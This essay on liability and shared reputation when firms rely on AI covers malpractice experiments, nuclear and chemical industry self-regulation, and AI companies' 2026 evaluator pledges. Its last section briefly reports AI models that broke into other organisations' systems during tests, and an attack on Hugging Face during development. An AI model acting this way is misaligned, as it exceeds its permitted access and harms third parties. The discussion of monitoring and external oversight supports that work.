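The defendants in *Hooper* and *Helling* had left out a precaution. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how people judge a doctor who accepts or overrules an AI. In March 2020 they gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend doses of chemotherapy. In each version, the AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the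 advice, and the patient was harmed. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and German doctors. In Germany, courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers for decisions rated more reasonable.

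| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the unusual dose and gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected the standard dose and gave the unusual one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

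Participants gave the highest ratings to doctors who followed both custom and the AI's advice. In 2020, they rated a doctor who overruled the AI to give standard care below one who followed the AI's advice to give an unusual dose. By 2023, they rated the two about equally. Standard care therefore protected doctors less than the older legal theory predicted when an AI had advised against it.

When most firms have automated a task, the machine's advice tends to match the custom, so a person who rejects that advice departs from both. This is the bottom row of the table, which has the lowest rating in every group. Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to follow AI would strengthen as its use became more common. But among American adults, the gap between the top and bottom rows shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71 between 2020 and 2023, while AI was spreading quickly. Differences in sampling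 and question wording might explain some of the drop, but it is hardly evidence for the prediction.

These ratings also differ from verdicts in that participants heard no expert witnesses and did not compare a hospital that had automated with one that had not. Tacconelli and colleagues note that there are still too few real negligence cases about medical AI to study instead.

In other experiments, which asked mock jurors for a verdict, an AI that made the same mistake as the defendant could help the defence. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the story mentioned no AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and almost three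 quarters when the AI had found it. Among people who heard that the AI had missed the bleed and were also told how often it wrongly cleared a scan, support for the patient fell to a third.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment by the same research group in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had wrongly overruled an AI. Almost 75% found against the radiologist when he or she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Careful firms can therefore lower their risk of liability for wrongly overruling an AI, but they have to pay for a second reading.

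### Two hospitals and one AI

Suppose most American hospitals, including Lake Hospital, use the same AI to read brain scans, and their staff look only at the scans it flags. Hill Hospital pays a radiologist to read every scan and lets the radiologist overrule the AI.

Each hospital sees 200 patients with a bleed a year. The AI misses 10 of them, so Lake misses 10. Hill's radiologist catches six of those but wrongly dismisses two bleeds that the AI had found, so Hill misses six. Every patient whose bleed goes unnoticed sues for $1 million.

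The AI's record shows that it was right about the two patients Hill dismissed, so suppose they have a 75% chance of winning in court, as in the Brown experiment. For patients the AI missed at either hospital, the chance depends on how much weight a court gives to custom.

| Chance that a patient wins when the AI missed the bleed | Lake pays | Hill pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, where custom is almost decisive | $0.5 million | $1.7 million |
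| 25% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 50%, as in the Brown experiment | $5.0 million | $3.5 million |

Where custom is almost decisive, Hill pays over three times as much as Lake although it harms fewer patients. At the rate from the Brown experiment, Hill pays less. So the law encourages automation only if courts are very forgiving of shared mistakes. In this example, they must be at least three times as forgiving of shared mistakes as of a person's. Hill also has to pay its radiologist, and if that costs an extra $1 million a year, Lake spends less overall whenever patients harmed by the AI's misses have less than about a 42% chance of winning.

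Hill should gain the most from its checks in a year with a common-mode failure. Suppose the supplier sends out a faulty update and the AI misses another 20 bleeds at every hospital. Hill's radiologist catches 12 of them. If patients have a 50% chance of winning, those catches save Hill $6 million. If the argument that nearly everyone relied on the same system lowers that chance to 5%, they save $600,000. Custom thus removes most of Hill's legal reward in the year when its checks prevent the most harm.

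Lake would also benefit from a general reluctance to find against doctors. Peters reviews research in which doctors won about half of the jury trials that independent medical reviewers thought the patients should have won. That leniency weakens the penalty for carelessness, whether or not the defendant's peers were careless too.

### When the law requires the machine

A rule that excuses hospitals for relying on AI could later make them liable for not using it. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that once AI diagnosis is demonstrably better than doctors', existing malpractice law will require hospitals to use it. They expect this to lead towards diagnosis by machine alone. A hospital that also paid a human reader would usually gain little, and would risk a lawsuit whenever the reader wrongly disagreed with the AI.

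Froomkin and colleagues also consider the effect on radiologists. Salaries might fall at first, which would slow their replacement, but in the long run demand could shrink to near zero, while medical students who cared about pay would choose other specialties. Hill would then struggle to hire a radiologist even if it valued one highly, just as Ash might struggle to find clerks who could run its older program. Froomkin and colleagues propose changing the standard of care so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

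A commentary published by Equitable Growth, an economic research organisation, objects that doctors can't be taken out of the process, because they later judge whether a diagnosis was correct. This is a good reason to expect some doctors to remain, but the doctor who discovers a missed bleed a week later may be a surgeon who plays no part in reading scans. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, doubts that better average results alone should oblige a doctor to use AI. In her view, the duty arises only if the hospital has endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information to judge it.

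Froomkin and colleagues' prediction also depends on the AI being better in a way a court could recognise. A system that was more accurate on ordinary days but failed everywhere at once every ten years might look better in every trial hospitals ran before the failure.

### Following an official framework

Legislators can give firms a written standard to follow instead of their rivals' habits. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI and gives companies several defences. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), one defence covers a company that substantially complies with the generative AI profile from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology or with another recognised AI risk framework. Another defence covers a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system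 misbehave.

The testing defence rewards a company for looking for faults, which is part of what careful firms pay for. The framework defence could have a more mixed effect. Ash could defend its checks by pointing to a published standard even if every rival had dropped similar checks. But Cedar, Dogwood and Elm could all satisfy the same framework while depending on the same supplier, and then present their paperwork as proof of care when that supplier failed.

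The defences have a narrow reach for now because only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas act, with penalties of $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*. A patient like Barbara Helling would sue for negligence instead, so the defences would not directly apply, although a hospital might still present its compliance with the act as evidence of reasonable care.

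Colorado's original AI law went further by presuming that companies complied if their risk programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US State Laws*. But the state rewrote the law in May 2026, before it took effect. The presumption would now mean little because the new version drops both the duty of care and the risk programme requirement, according to Secure Privacy's *Texas TRAIGA compliance requirements*, a guide by a compliance company.

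### Suing the supplier

Patients might also sue the company that made the AI. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof that it was careless. The firm best able to test an update would then pay for its faults, and it could not excuse itself by showing that all its customers relied on the product. Such suits may prevent shared failures better than suing hospitals one by one.

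Making the supplier pay could still weaken selection among its customers. If the supplier paid for all the harm from its faulty update, Lake would recover more than Hill because more of Lake's patients were hurt. Hill would have paid for its radiologist and received nothing for the patients the radiologist saved. The payments would favour the delegating firm, as a rescue does, although the money would come from the company at fault instead of taxpayers. A small supplier might also run out of money long before it had paid everyone.

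How courts divide liability between supplier and customer could matter even more. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* describes a proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues that the developer should be liable only if the provider used the software properly and carefully. A clinician who used it only as an aid would be liable instead. The proposal is attractive because it makes developers answer for systems they sell as able to work alone. But if the brain-scan AI were such a system, Lake could pass the cost of its 10 missed bleeds to the developer, while Hill, whose radiologist treats the AI as an aid, would have to pay for all six of its own.

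## When careful firms share the blame

A firm can suffer for a rival's failure even when they share no supplier, model or practice. After news of contaminated spinach, people bought fewer salad products of every kind, including those from companies whose crops were clean. In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued that firms in an industry share a reputation commons, something like a fishery that any one boat can help to ruin. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that a commons exists when a firm's actions change what observers think of its rivals, but not when observers can judge each firm on its own conduct.

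Only one firm fails here, so this is not a common-mode failure in the engineering sense. A second supplier or an older program would not protect a careful firm, because the damage comes from what customers, investors and regulators believe about it. But if careful and delegating rivals lose together, the effect on competition can be much the same as in such a failure.

### Why blame spreads

In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram give three reasons why careful firms share the blame for another firm's failure. Firms in an industry use similar technology and methods, so people take one firm as typical of the rest. Outsiders often don't have the resources to find out how the firms differ. And people remember shocking events best, so a disaster at one company affects their impression of the whole industry.

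Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Suppose employers think AI payroll is equally likely to be sound, which gives each firm a 5% chance of a serious blunder in any year, or flawed, which gives each firm a 25% chance. They therefore put every firm's risk at 15%. Then Elm pays thousands of workers the wrong amount. Such a blunder is five times as likely if the method is flawed, so employers now put every firm's risk at about 22%, including Ash's. If they also counted the four firms that had a clean year, they would raise their estimate only to about 18%. Employers who remember Elm's blunder and forget the firms without one therefore blame Ash more than the evidence supports.

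Some outsiders penalise a whole industry because doing so is simpler. The American government could not work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, Barnett and King write, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, chemical industry managers complained that insurers were treating even operations that posed no danger to the public the same way as the Bhopal plant.

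Careful firms may even attract more than their share of the blame. Nike and Starbucks faced protests and boycotts over working conditions at their suppliers, though conditions at their rivals' suppliers were no better and sometimes worse. Yue and Ingram cite research suggesting that activists see responsible firms as easy targets because they are more likely to give in. A campaign against AI payroll might start with Ash for the same reason.

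### Lost trust and gained customers

A rival's failure also sends its customers looking for another firm. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, measured the net result of this competitive effect and the opposite one, contagion, by tracking competitors' share prices when a firm announced bankruptcy. On average, the competitors lost 1% of their value.

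Competitors lost significantly more in industries with a lot of debt, and in those whose shares usually rose and fell with the bankrupt firm's. Debt magnifies shareholders' losses. If a firm has £100 million of assets and owes £80 million, a 5% fall in the value of its assets costs its shareholders a quarter of their stake. Where shares usually move together, the firms probably depend on the same conditions, so investors can learn more about the others from one bankruptcy. But competitors gained in industries with little debt and only a few large firms, where each survivor could expect a good share of the failed firm's customers.

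The 1% loss may be fair to the competitors, because a bankruptcy may reveal that demand has fallen for everyone. It is also an average, so it can't show whether investors marked down well-run competitors as much as badly run ones.

In *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, Cheng and McDonald found that surviving airlines gained when a competitor went bankrupt, while surviving railroads lost. They attribute the difference to market structure. A likely reason is that a passenger can often book with another airline, while a factory beside one railway line can't easily switch, but two industries are too few to be sure.

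The effect on rivals can also change as failures accumulate. When one American state banned alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighbouring states, according to research that Yue and Ingram describe. Once many nearby states had bans, there were fewer local breweries, because the whole trade had begun to look illegitimate. Similarly, rivals might benefit from an industry's first scandal but be hurt by its fifth.

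Contagion can also make it harder for a careful firm to take on a failed rival's customers. According to *Industry contagion in loan spreads*, companies pay significantly higher interest margins on loans taken out in the two years surrounding a rival's bankruptcy, though the increase is smaller in concentrated industries. If Ash had to borrow to hire clerks for Elm's former customers, it might pay more interest because Elm had failed.

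The earlier payroll example shows how much this matters to selection. Elm blundered on its own one year in five and lost £7.5 million each time. Avoiding these blunders was therefore worth £1.5 million a year, while the checks cost £1 million. Suppose now that Cedar and Dogwood blunder as often as Elm, at different times, and that Ash and Birch never do. The table gives the yearly value of caution to a careful firm, before subtracting the cost of the checks, for different reactions to each blunder.

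| What happens to rivals after a blunder | Value of caution per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | £1.50 million |
| All four share the customers who leave | £1.63 million |
| All four lose a fifth as much as the firm at fault | £1.20 million |
| All four lose half as much | £0.75 million |
| Only the other delegating firms lose a fifth as much | £2.10 million |

Caution is no longer an advantage once every rival loses more than a third as much as the firm at fault. The threshold was also a third when the loss came from a shared supplier. But if blame spreads only among firms that delegate, caution is more valuable than it would be if blame did not spread.

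### Accidents at chemical plants

Barnett and King measured how far blame spread after 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each accident. An accident with an average number of injuries, about 3.5, cut the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%. It cut the price of other companies in the same line of business by 0.15%, about a ninth as much. If a worker died, the responsible company's price fell by about 4% and the others' by about 1%, roughly a quarter as much. Both fractions are below one-third, the level at which caution stopped being worthwhile in the payroll example.

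The losses to other companies changed a lot over time. Before Bhopal, an accident cost other companies in the same business about 0.3% of their value on average. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, it cost them about 1.1%, as much as the companies at fault lost on average over the two decades. Unless the companies at fault also lost far more than usual in those years, a good safety record was worth little to investors just when the public was most worried about chemicals. From 1990, after the industry had set up a joint safety programme called Responsible Care, other companies lost almost nothing.

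Only about 4% of Barnett and King's observations date from before Bhopal, so the 0.3% figure may be based on about four accidents. The rise after Bhopal still fits what managers said at the time. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled realising that his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer if another company had an accident.

Barnett and King also cite a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did. If that were typical, a firm would lose more from its rivals' mistakes than from its own and would gain nothing from caution. But General Motors was the largest of the three, which may explain the result if the study measured losses in dollars.

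### Which firms look alike

Customers may group firms by traits that have little to do with how careful the firms are. Stefan Jonsson, Henrich Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve studied this in a 2009 paper on Skandia, a Swedish insurance company that had three scandals in the early 2000s. In one, the press revealed that close relatives of its top managers were renting flats very cheaply. All three scandals concerned the insurer, and the company that managed Skandia's mutual funds had done nothing wrong. Greve writes in INSEAD Knowledge that customers withdrew money from the Skandia funds anyway, and also punished fund companies owned by other, innocent insurers.

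For the second group of fund companies, the resemblance was ownership by an insurer. Ownership is a poor guide to how honestly or how well a company manages money, and a company can't easily change its owner. Customers who avoided insurers' funds were therefore selecting companies by ownership rather than caution.

The payroll firms have the same problem if employers sort them by whether they use AI. Ash and Elm would both lose customers to firms that still do everything by hand. If employers instead sorted them by whether a person checks the pay run, they would leave Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, and Ash would gain customers. Which of these happens depends partly on what the firms tell their customers. A careful firm makes itself easier to blame if it advertises the same advanced AI as its rivals and doesn't mention its clerks.

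### The plant that survived the tsunami

A careful firm may share the blame for a competitor's failure even after publicly passing a severe test. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at Tokyo Electric's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and had three reactors of the same type. According to World Nuclear News' *First BWR restarts in Japan* (2024), the earthquake knocked out four of the plant's five outside power lines, but the fifth supplied enough power to bring all three reactors to cold shutdown, a stable state in which the fuel stays cool. The plant stood on an embankment more than 14 metres above sea level, which kept out most of the water.

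The high ground saved Tohoku from a disaster. Tokyo Electric lost its plant for good and faced an enormous clean-up and claims from people who had to leave their homes.

The ground was only just high enough, however. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the earthquake lowered it by a metre and that the waves were about 13 metres high. Water still flooded the basement of the second reactor, and its building had more than 1,000 cracks. If the last power line had failed too, the plant would have needed its emergency generators.

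Despite its success, Tohoku did not restart the second reactor until 29 October 2024, more than 13 years after the earthquake. It had applied in December 2013 for a review under Japan's new safety standards, and the regulator approved the reactor in February 2020. By the restart, Tohoku had spent ¥570 billion on stronger buildings, higher sea walls and other safety measures, according to Arab News Japan. It had also decided to scrap the oldest reactor, and the third still had no clearance to restart.

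Tohoku also lost the electricity that the second reactor would have generated during the closure. The reactor has a capacity of 796 megawatts. If it had run four fifths of the time, it would have generated about 70 billion kilowatt-hours over 13 years. If Tohoku paid ¥5 more for each kilowatt-hour it had to replace, the lost electricity would add about ¥360 billion to the cost of the closure.

Bloomberg's *Japan to restart nuclear power plant closest to 2011 earthquake* (2024) attributes Onagawa's long closure to the strict rules that followed Fukushima, which applied to every nuclear operator. Onagawa's second reactor was the thirteenth in Japan to restart, and most of the reactors that have restarted are of a different type and stand in the west of the country, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Since the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan has restarted 14 nuclear reactors*.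 Tohoku therefore still did far better than Tokyo Electric, but worse than companies in the west whose reactors had not faced the tsunami. Shared blame removed any advantage that Tohoku's caution might have given it over these untested companies.

At least some of the delay was justified, though. The regulator had good reason to look harder at a damaged plant with the same type of reactor on the same coast, and one narrow escape is weak evidence that a plant would survive a larger wave. About a third of the 13 years came after the approval, while Tohoku was finishing the required upgrades and needed the consent of local authorities. Damage at Onagawa, a danger that the plants really did share, and the loss of trust in nuclear power all contributed to the delay, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell how much each added.

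Competition could not have rewarded Tohoku much in any case. Japanese households could not choose their electricity company until 2016, by which time all of Onagawa's reactors had been idle for five years.

### When outsiders can tell firms apart

Yue and Ingram point out that the problem of a shared reputation disappears if a firm can set itself apart from its industry. The four AI developers tried to do this in their statements about the Irregular incidents, but a company's claims about itself are weak evidence.

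Certificates are better evidence under three conditions, which Barnett and King take from the economics of signalling. The certificate must be worth earning for careful firms but not for careless ones. A credible judge, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance. Customers, investors or regulators must be able to reward or punish individual firms.

Suppose an auditor charges £200,000 a year to certify that people recheck a firm's pay runs. Ash already has checkers, so it would pay only the fee. Elm would also have to hire checkers for £1 million a year, so it would pay £1.2 million. If the certificate brings in £500,000 of extra profit, Ash buys it and Elm doesn't, and employers can tell them apart. If it brings in £1.5 million, Elm buys it too. Employers can then no longer use the certificate to tell the firms apart, but only because Elm has become careful, which is better for the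 workers.

Responsible Care did not work like this. Its members lost as much as non-members when another company had an accident. Critics complained at the time that no outsider checked whether members followed the rules, so investors could learn little about any one company from its membership. King has since concluded that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*.

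An auditor can certify only what the audit covers. An auditor could confirm that the clerks at Ash recheck every pay run but miss that they check the results against the supplier's own tables. Ratings based on past accidents have a different weakness, because serious failures are rare. A delegating firm that blunders one year in five has about a one in three chance of a clean record over five years. If it did have a clean record, a customer who looked only at that would rate it as highly as Ash.

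Information given out before an accident can also stop blame from spreading. Barnett and King reason that if people already know how likely a company is to have accidents, they learn little from a new one. From 1990, accidents at members of the Responsible Care programme did less harm to other companies than accidents elsewhere, and Barnett and King think the members' openness was the reason. Members ran thousands of plant tours. One city manager who toured a local Exxon plant said he had lost his earlier fears, though he still expected accidents.

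Openness may matter more in new industries. Barnett and King quote research on risk, according to which a deadly train crash may cause little public alarm because people understand trains, while a small incident at a nuclear waste store can cause a lot. To most people, an AI failure is more like the nuclear incident, so blame probably spreads further among firms that use AI than among railways.

Public incident reports would help outsiders only if firms looked for incidents equally hard. If Ash examines every pay run and publishes 40 errors, while Elm examines none and publishes two, employers who count reports will move to Elm. The counts would be comparable if a rule required every firm to have an outsider check the same proportion of its pay runs and to publish the results.

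## Industry bodies that police their own members

An industry could make its own rule requiring outside checks instead of waiting for a government to impose one. Firms have a reason to do this when a rival's carelessness can cost them money. But checks also cost money, and each firm does best if only the others pay for them.

Suppose a payroll firm's blunder costs it £4 million and costs each of its four rivals £1 million in lost trust. Without rechecking its pay runs, a firm blunders one year in five. Rechecking costs £1 million a year and prevents every blunder. It saves the firm an average of £800,000 a year, which is less than it costs, but it also saves each rival an average of £200,000. If all five firms recheck, each spends £1 million a year and avoids an average of £1.6 million in losses, so all are better off. Yet any one of them could gain another £200,000 a year by stopping.

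An industry body could remove this temptation by fining firms that stop. If it caught every such firm, any fine above £200,000 a year would be enough. If it caught one in four, the fine would have to be more than £800,000.

Self-policing is also easier when an industry has few firms. Suppose an inspection costs £100,000 a year and would make Elm recheck. Each of Elm's four rivals would gain £200,000 a year, so any of them would pay the whole cost itself. If the same £4 million of blame fell on 49 rivals, each would gain about £16,000 a year, and none would do so.

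A body that works in this way makes Cedar, Dogwood and Elm pay for the checks that Ash already pays for, so Ash no longer loses customers to cheaper rivals, but it doesn't strengthen selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses two ways such a body can fail besides free riding. Careless firms may join to hide among careful ones, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also accept the rules and skip the work, which is a form of moral hazard.

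### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same maker. Operators there had also cut back the cooling water, but they noticed the open valve in time. Nobody had clearly warned the Three Mile Island operators about the problem.

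Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its founding chairman, whom Barnett and King quote, said that each licensee was "a hostage of each other licensee". One of INPO's jobs was to pass on warnings like the one from Davis-Besse.

INPO also sends a team to inspect each plant about every two years. The team includes staff on loan from other operators, who watch the control room, maintenance work and training. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives when they meet, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. The operators' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

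INPO could not always correct a plant's managers by embarrassing them. It criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company's top managers left the next year, partly because of pressure from INPO. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

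*Hostages of Each Other*, which Rees based on more than a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident and presents INPO as a powerful force for change. The industry's figures did improve. A typical American reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times in 1980 and about once a year by the early 1990s. Output rose from about 56% of the maximum in 1980 to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

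These figures are weak evidence about the risk of a meltdown, because operators lose money whenever a reactor stops and would have wanted fewer shutdowns anyway. Every operator joined INPO, so there is no group of non-members for comparison. The accident also led to more regulation and stricter enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out, so INPO was not the only change.

But the regulator was not always strict. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had not fully carried out, at 62 or more plants. The NRC had declared some of these issues resolved as early as 1978. These delays make it less likely that the NRC alone caused the gains, but they also count against INPO, whose teams visited the same plants. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten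 through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage for years.

Unlike payroll firms, most nuclear operators were local monopolies whose prices state regulators set, so a careful operator didn't lose customers to a careless one and could usually pass on the cost of its checks. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) therefore never had to resist the kind of competition that leads firms to drop such checks.

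### Chemical companies after Bhopal

Chemical companies competed with each other, and in 1989 their trade association set up Responsible Care. Over the previous decade, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. In polls cited by King and Lenox, only people living within a few miles of a chemical plant distinguished individual companies from the industry. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations had imposed them only where citizens and the government thought an industry was unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

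Members of Responsible Care had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the rules didn't specify results. One rule required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

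King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic releases between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the expected pollution from a plant of a given size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far it differed from that estimate.

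The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their industry, and in the main comparison they then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer significant, but too few companies joined or left during the period for this test to be very informative. Neither method gave any sign that membership sped up improvement.

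The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by directing outside pressure towards companies that had not joined. Members may also have reported their pollution more fully, which would have made them look worse at the start. The study didn't examine worker accidents or separate unexpected releases from routine ones, so members might have done better at preventing accidents.

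Responsible Care was more successful at limiting shared blame, which almost disappeared after 1990. Barnett and King estimate that before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association cost other chemical companies about 0.8 percentage points more of their share value than an accident at a non-member. That extra loss disappeared once the programme began. They also tested whether investors had forgotten about Bhopal, and found no significant effect of the time since the disaster.

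The two studies suggest that the industry repaired much of its reputation without its members polluting less than they otherwise would have. The better reputation can still help a careful company, which loses less when a rival has an accident, but it also gives the industry less reason to check its members. King and Lenox also warn that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, and that a company accused of negligence could cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice.

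### Why INPO had more power over its members

INPO had outside help in punishing bad performance, because the NRC could shut a plant and the insurer could charge it more. The chemical industry's association could do little without risking an antitrust case, because the law limits how far competitors can punish each other. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge each firm and don't compete with it.

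INPO also had fewer members, who had more to lose from each other's mistakes. Each visiting team included people who ran the same kind of plant, so a manager had little chance of misleading them. The two cases can't show which of these features mattered most, since INPO had all of them and Responsible Care had none. The evidence is stronger for Responsible Care's failure than for INPO's success, because only the chemical study compared members with non-members.

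The following table compares both bodies with the AI companies' collective commitments of 2026.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | AI commitments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every US nuclear operator | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies | Six companies that signed the White House Accord |
| Who checks | INPO staff and people from other operators | Each company checks itself | Evaluators that each company chooses |
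| Penalty for doing badly | Embarrassment, higher premiums, action by the NRC | None in practice | None under the Accord |
| Competition between members | Little | Strong | Strong |

### What AI companies have promised

AI companies also have a shared reputation to protect, especially after several of them disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, some at Irregular. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. It helps its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, much as INPO passes warnings between plants. Unlike INPO, the Forum started without inspectors, grades or penalties.

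In July 2026 AI company employees wrote a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made the same pledge.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access much like an employee's. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), one such evaluator argues that testing the finished model is not enough, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. Tests of the final version couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research would gain work if companies embedded evaluators, but its example is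 a good one.

Anthropic went furthest in carrying out the pledge. In October it gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

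These terms are much stricter than Responsible Care's self-assessments, and METR plans to publish its results, whereas INPO does not publish its own. But Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before publishing. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets.

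The companies also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess. But Anthropic has run a joint business group with the consulting firm Accenture since the two announced a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation directly. It also describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A consultant who wants to keep a large client has a reason to soften bad news, whereas the staff INPO borrows return to another operator that would suffer if the plant they evaluated had an accident.

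On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hopes it is a first step towards that access.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, but if other employees believe it, they will tell evaluators less, whatever access the contract grants.

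METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its contracts allow, it could find a fault at one company and then check for it at the other, as INPO does for nuclear plants. But if METR's methods miss a danger, both companies could miss it too.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

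Two months later, on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aimed to have the board committees meet by the same date.

Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise. But a company could meet all of them with a weak auditor, just as members of Responsible Care could meet a rule on waste by saving paper. The Accord has no single inspector to grade all six companies on the same scale, so customers and insurers would find it hard to compare them.

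Having only six members should help, because if a disaster at one would damage them all, each has a large stake in the others' safety, like the payroll firms in the five-firm example. However, other companies also train advanced models, and a signatory that slowed down to meet the standards could lose customers to them. The Accord also refers to companies that deploy advanced models. There are far more of these, and it is not yet clear whether they will adopt it.

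### Antitrust law and the fear of regulation

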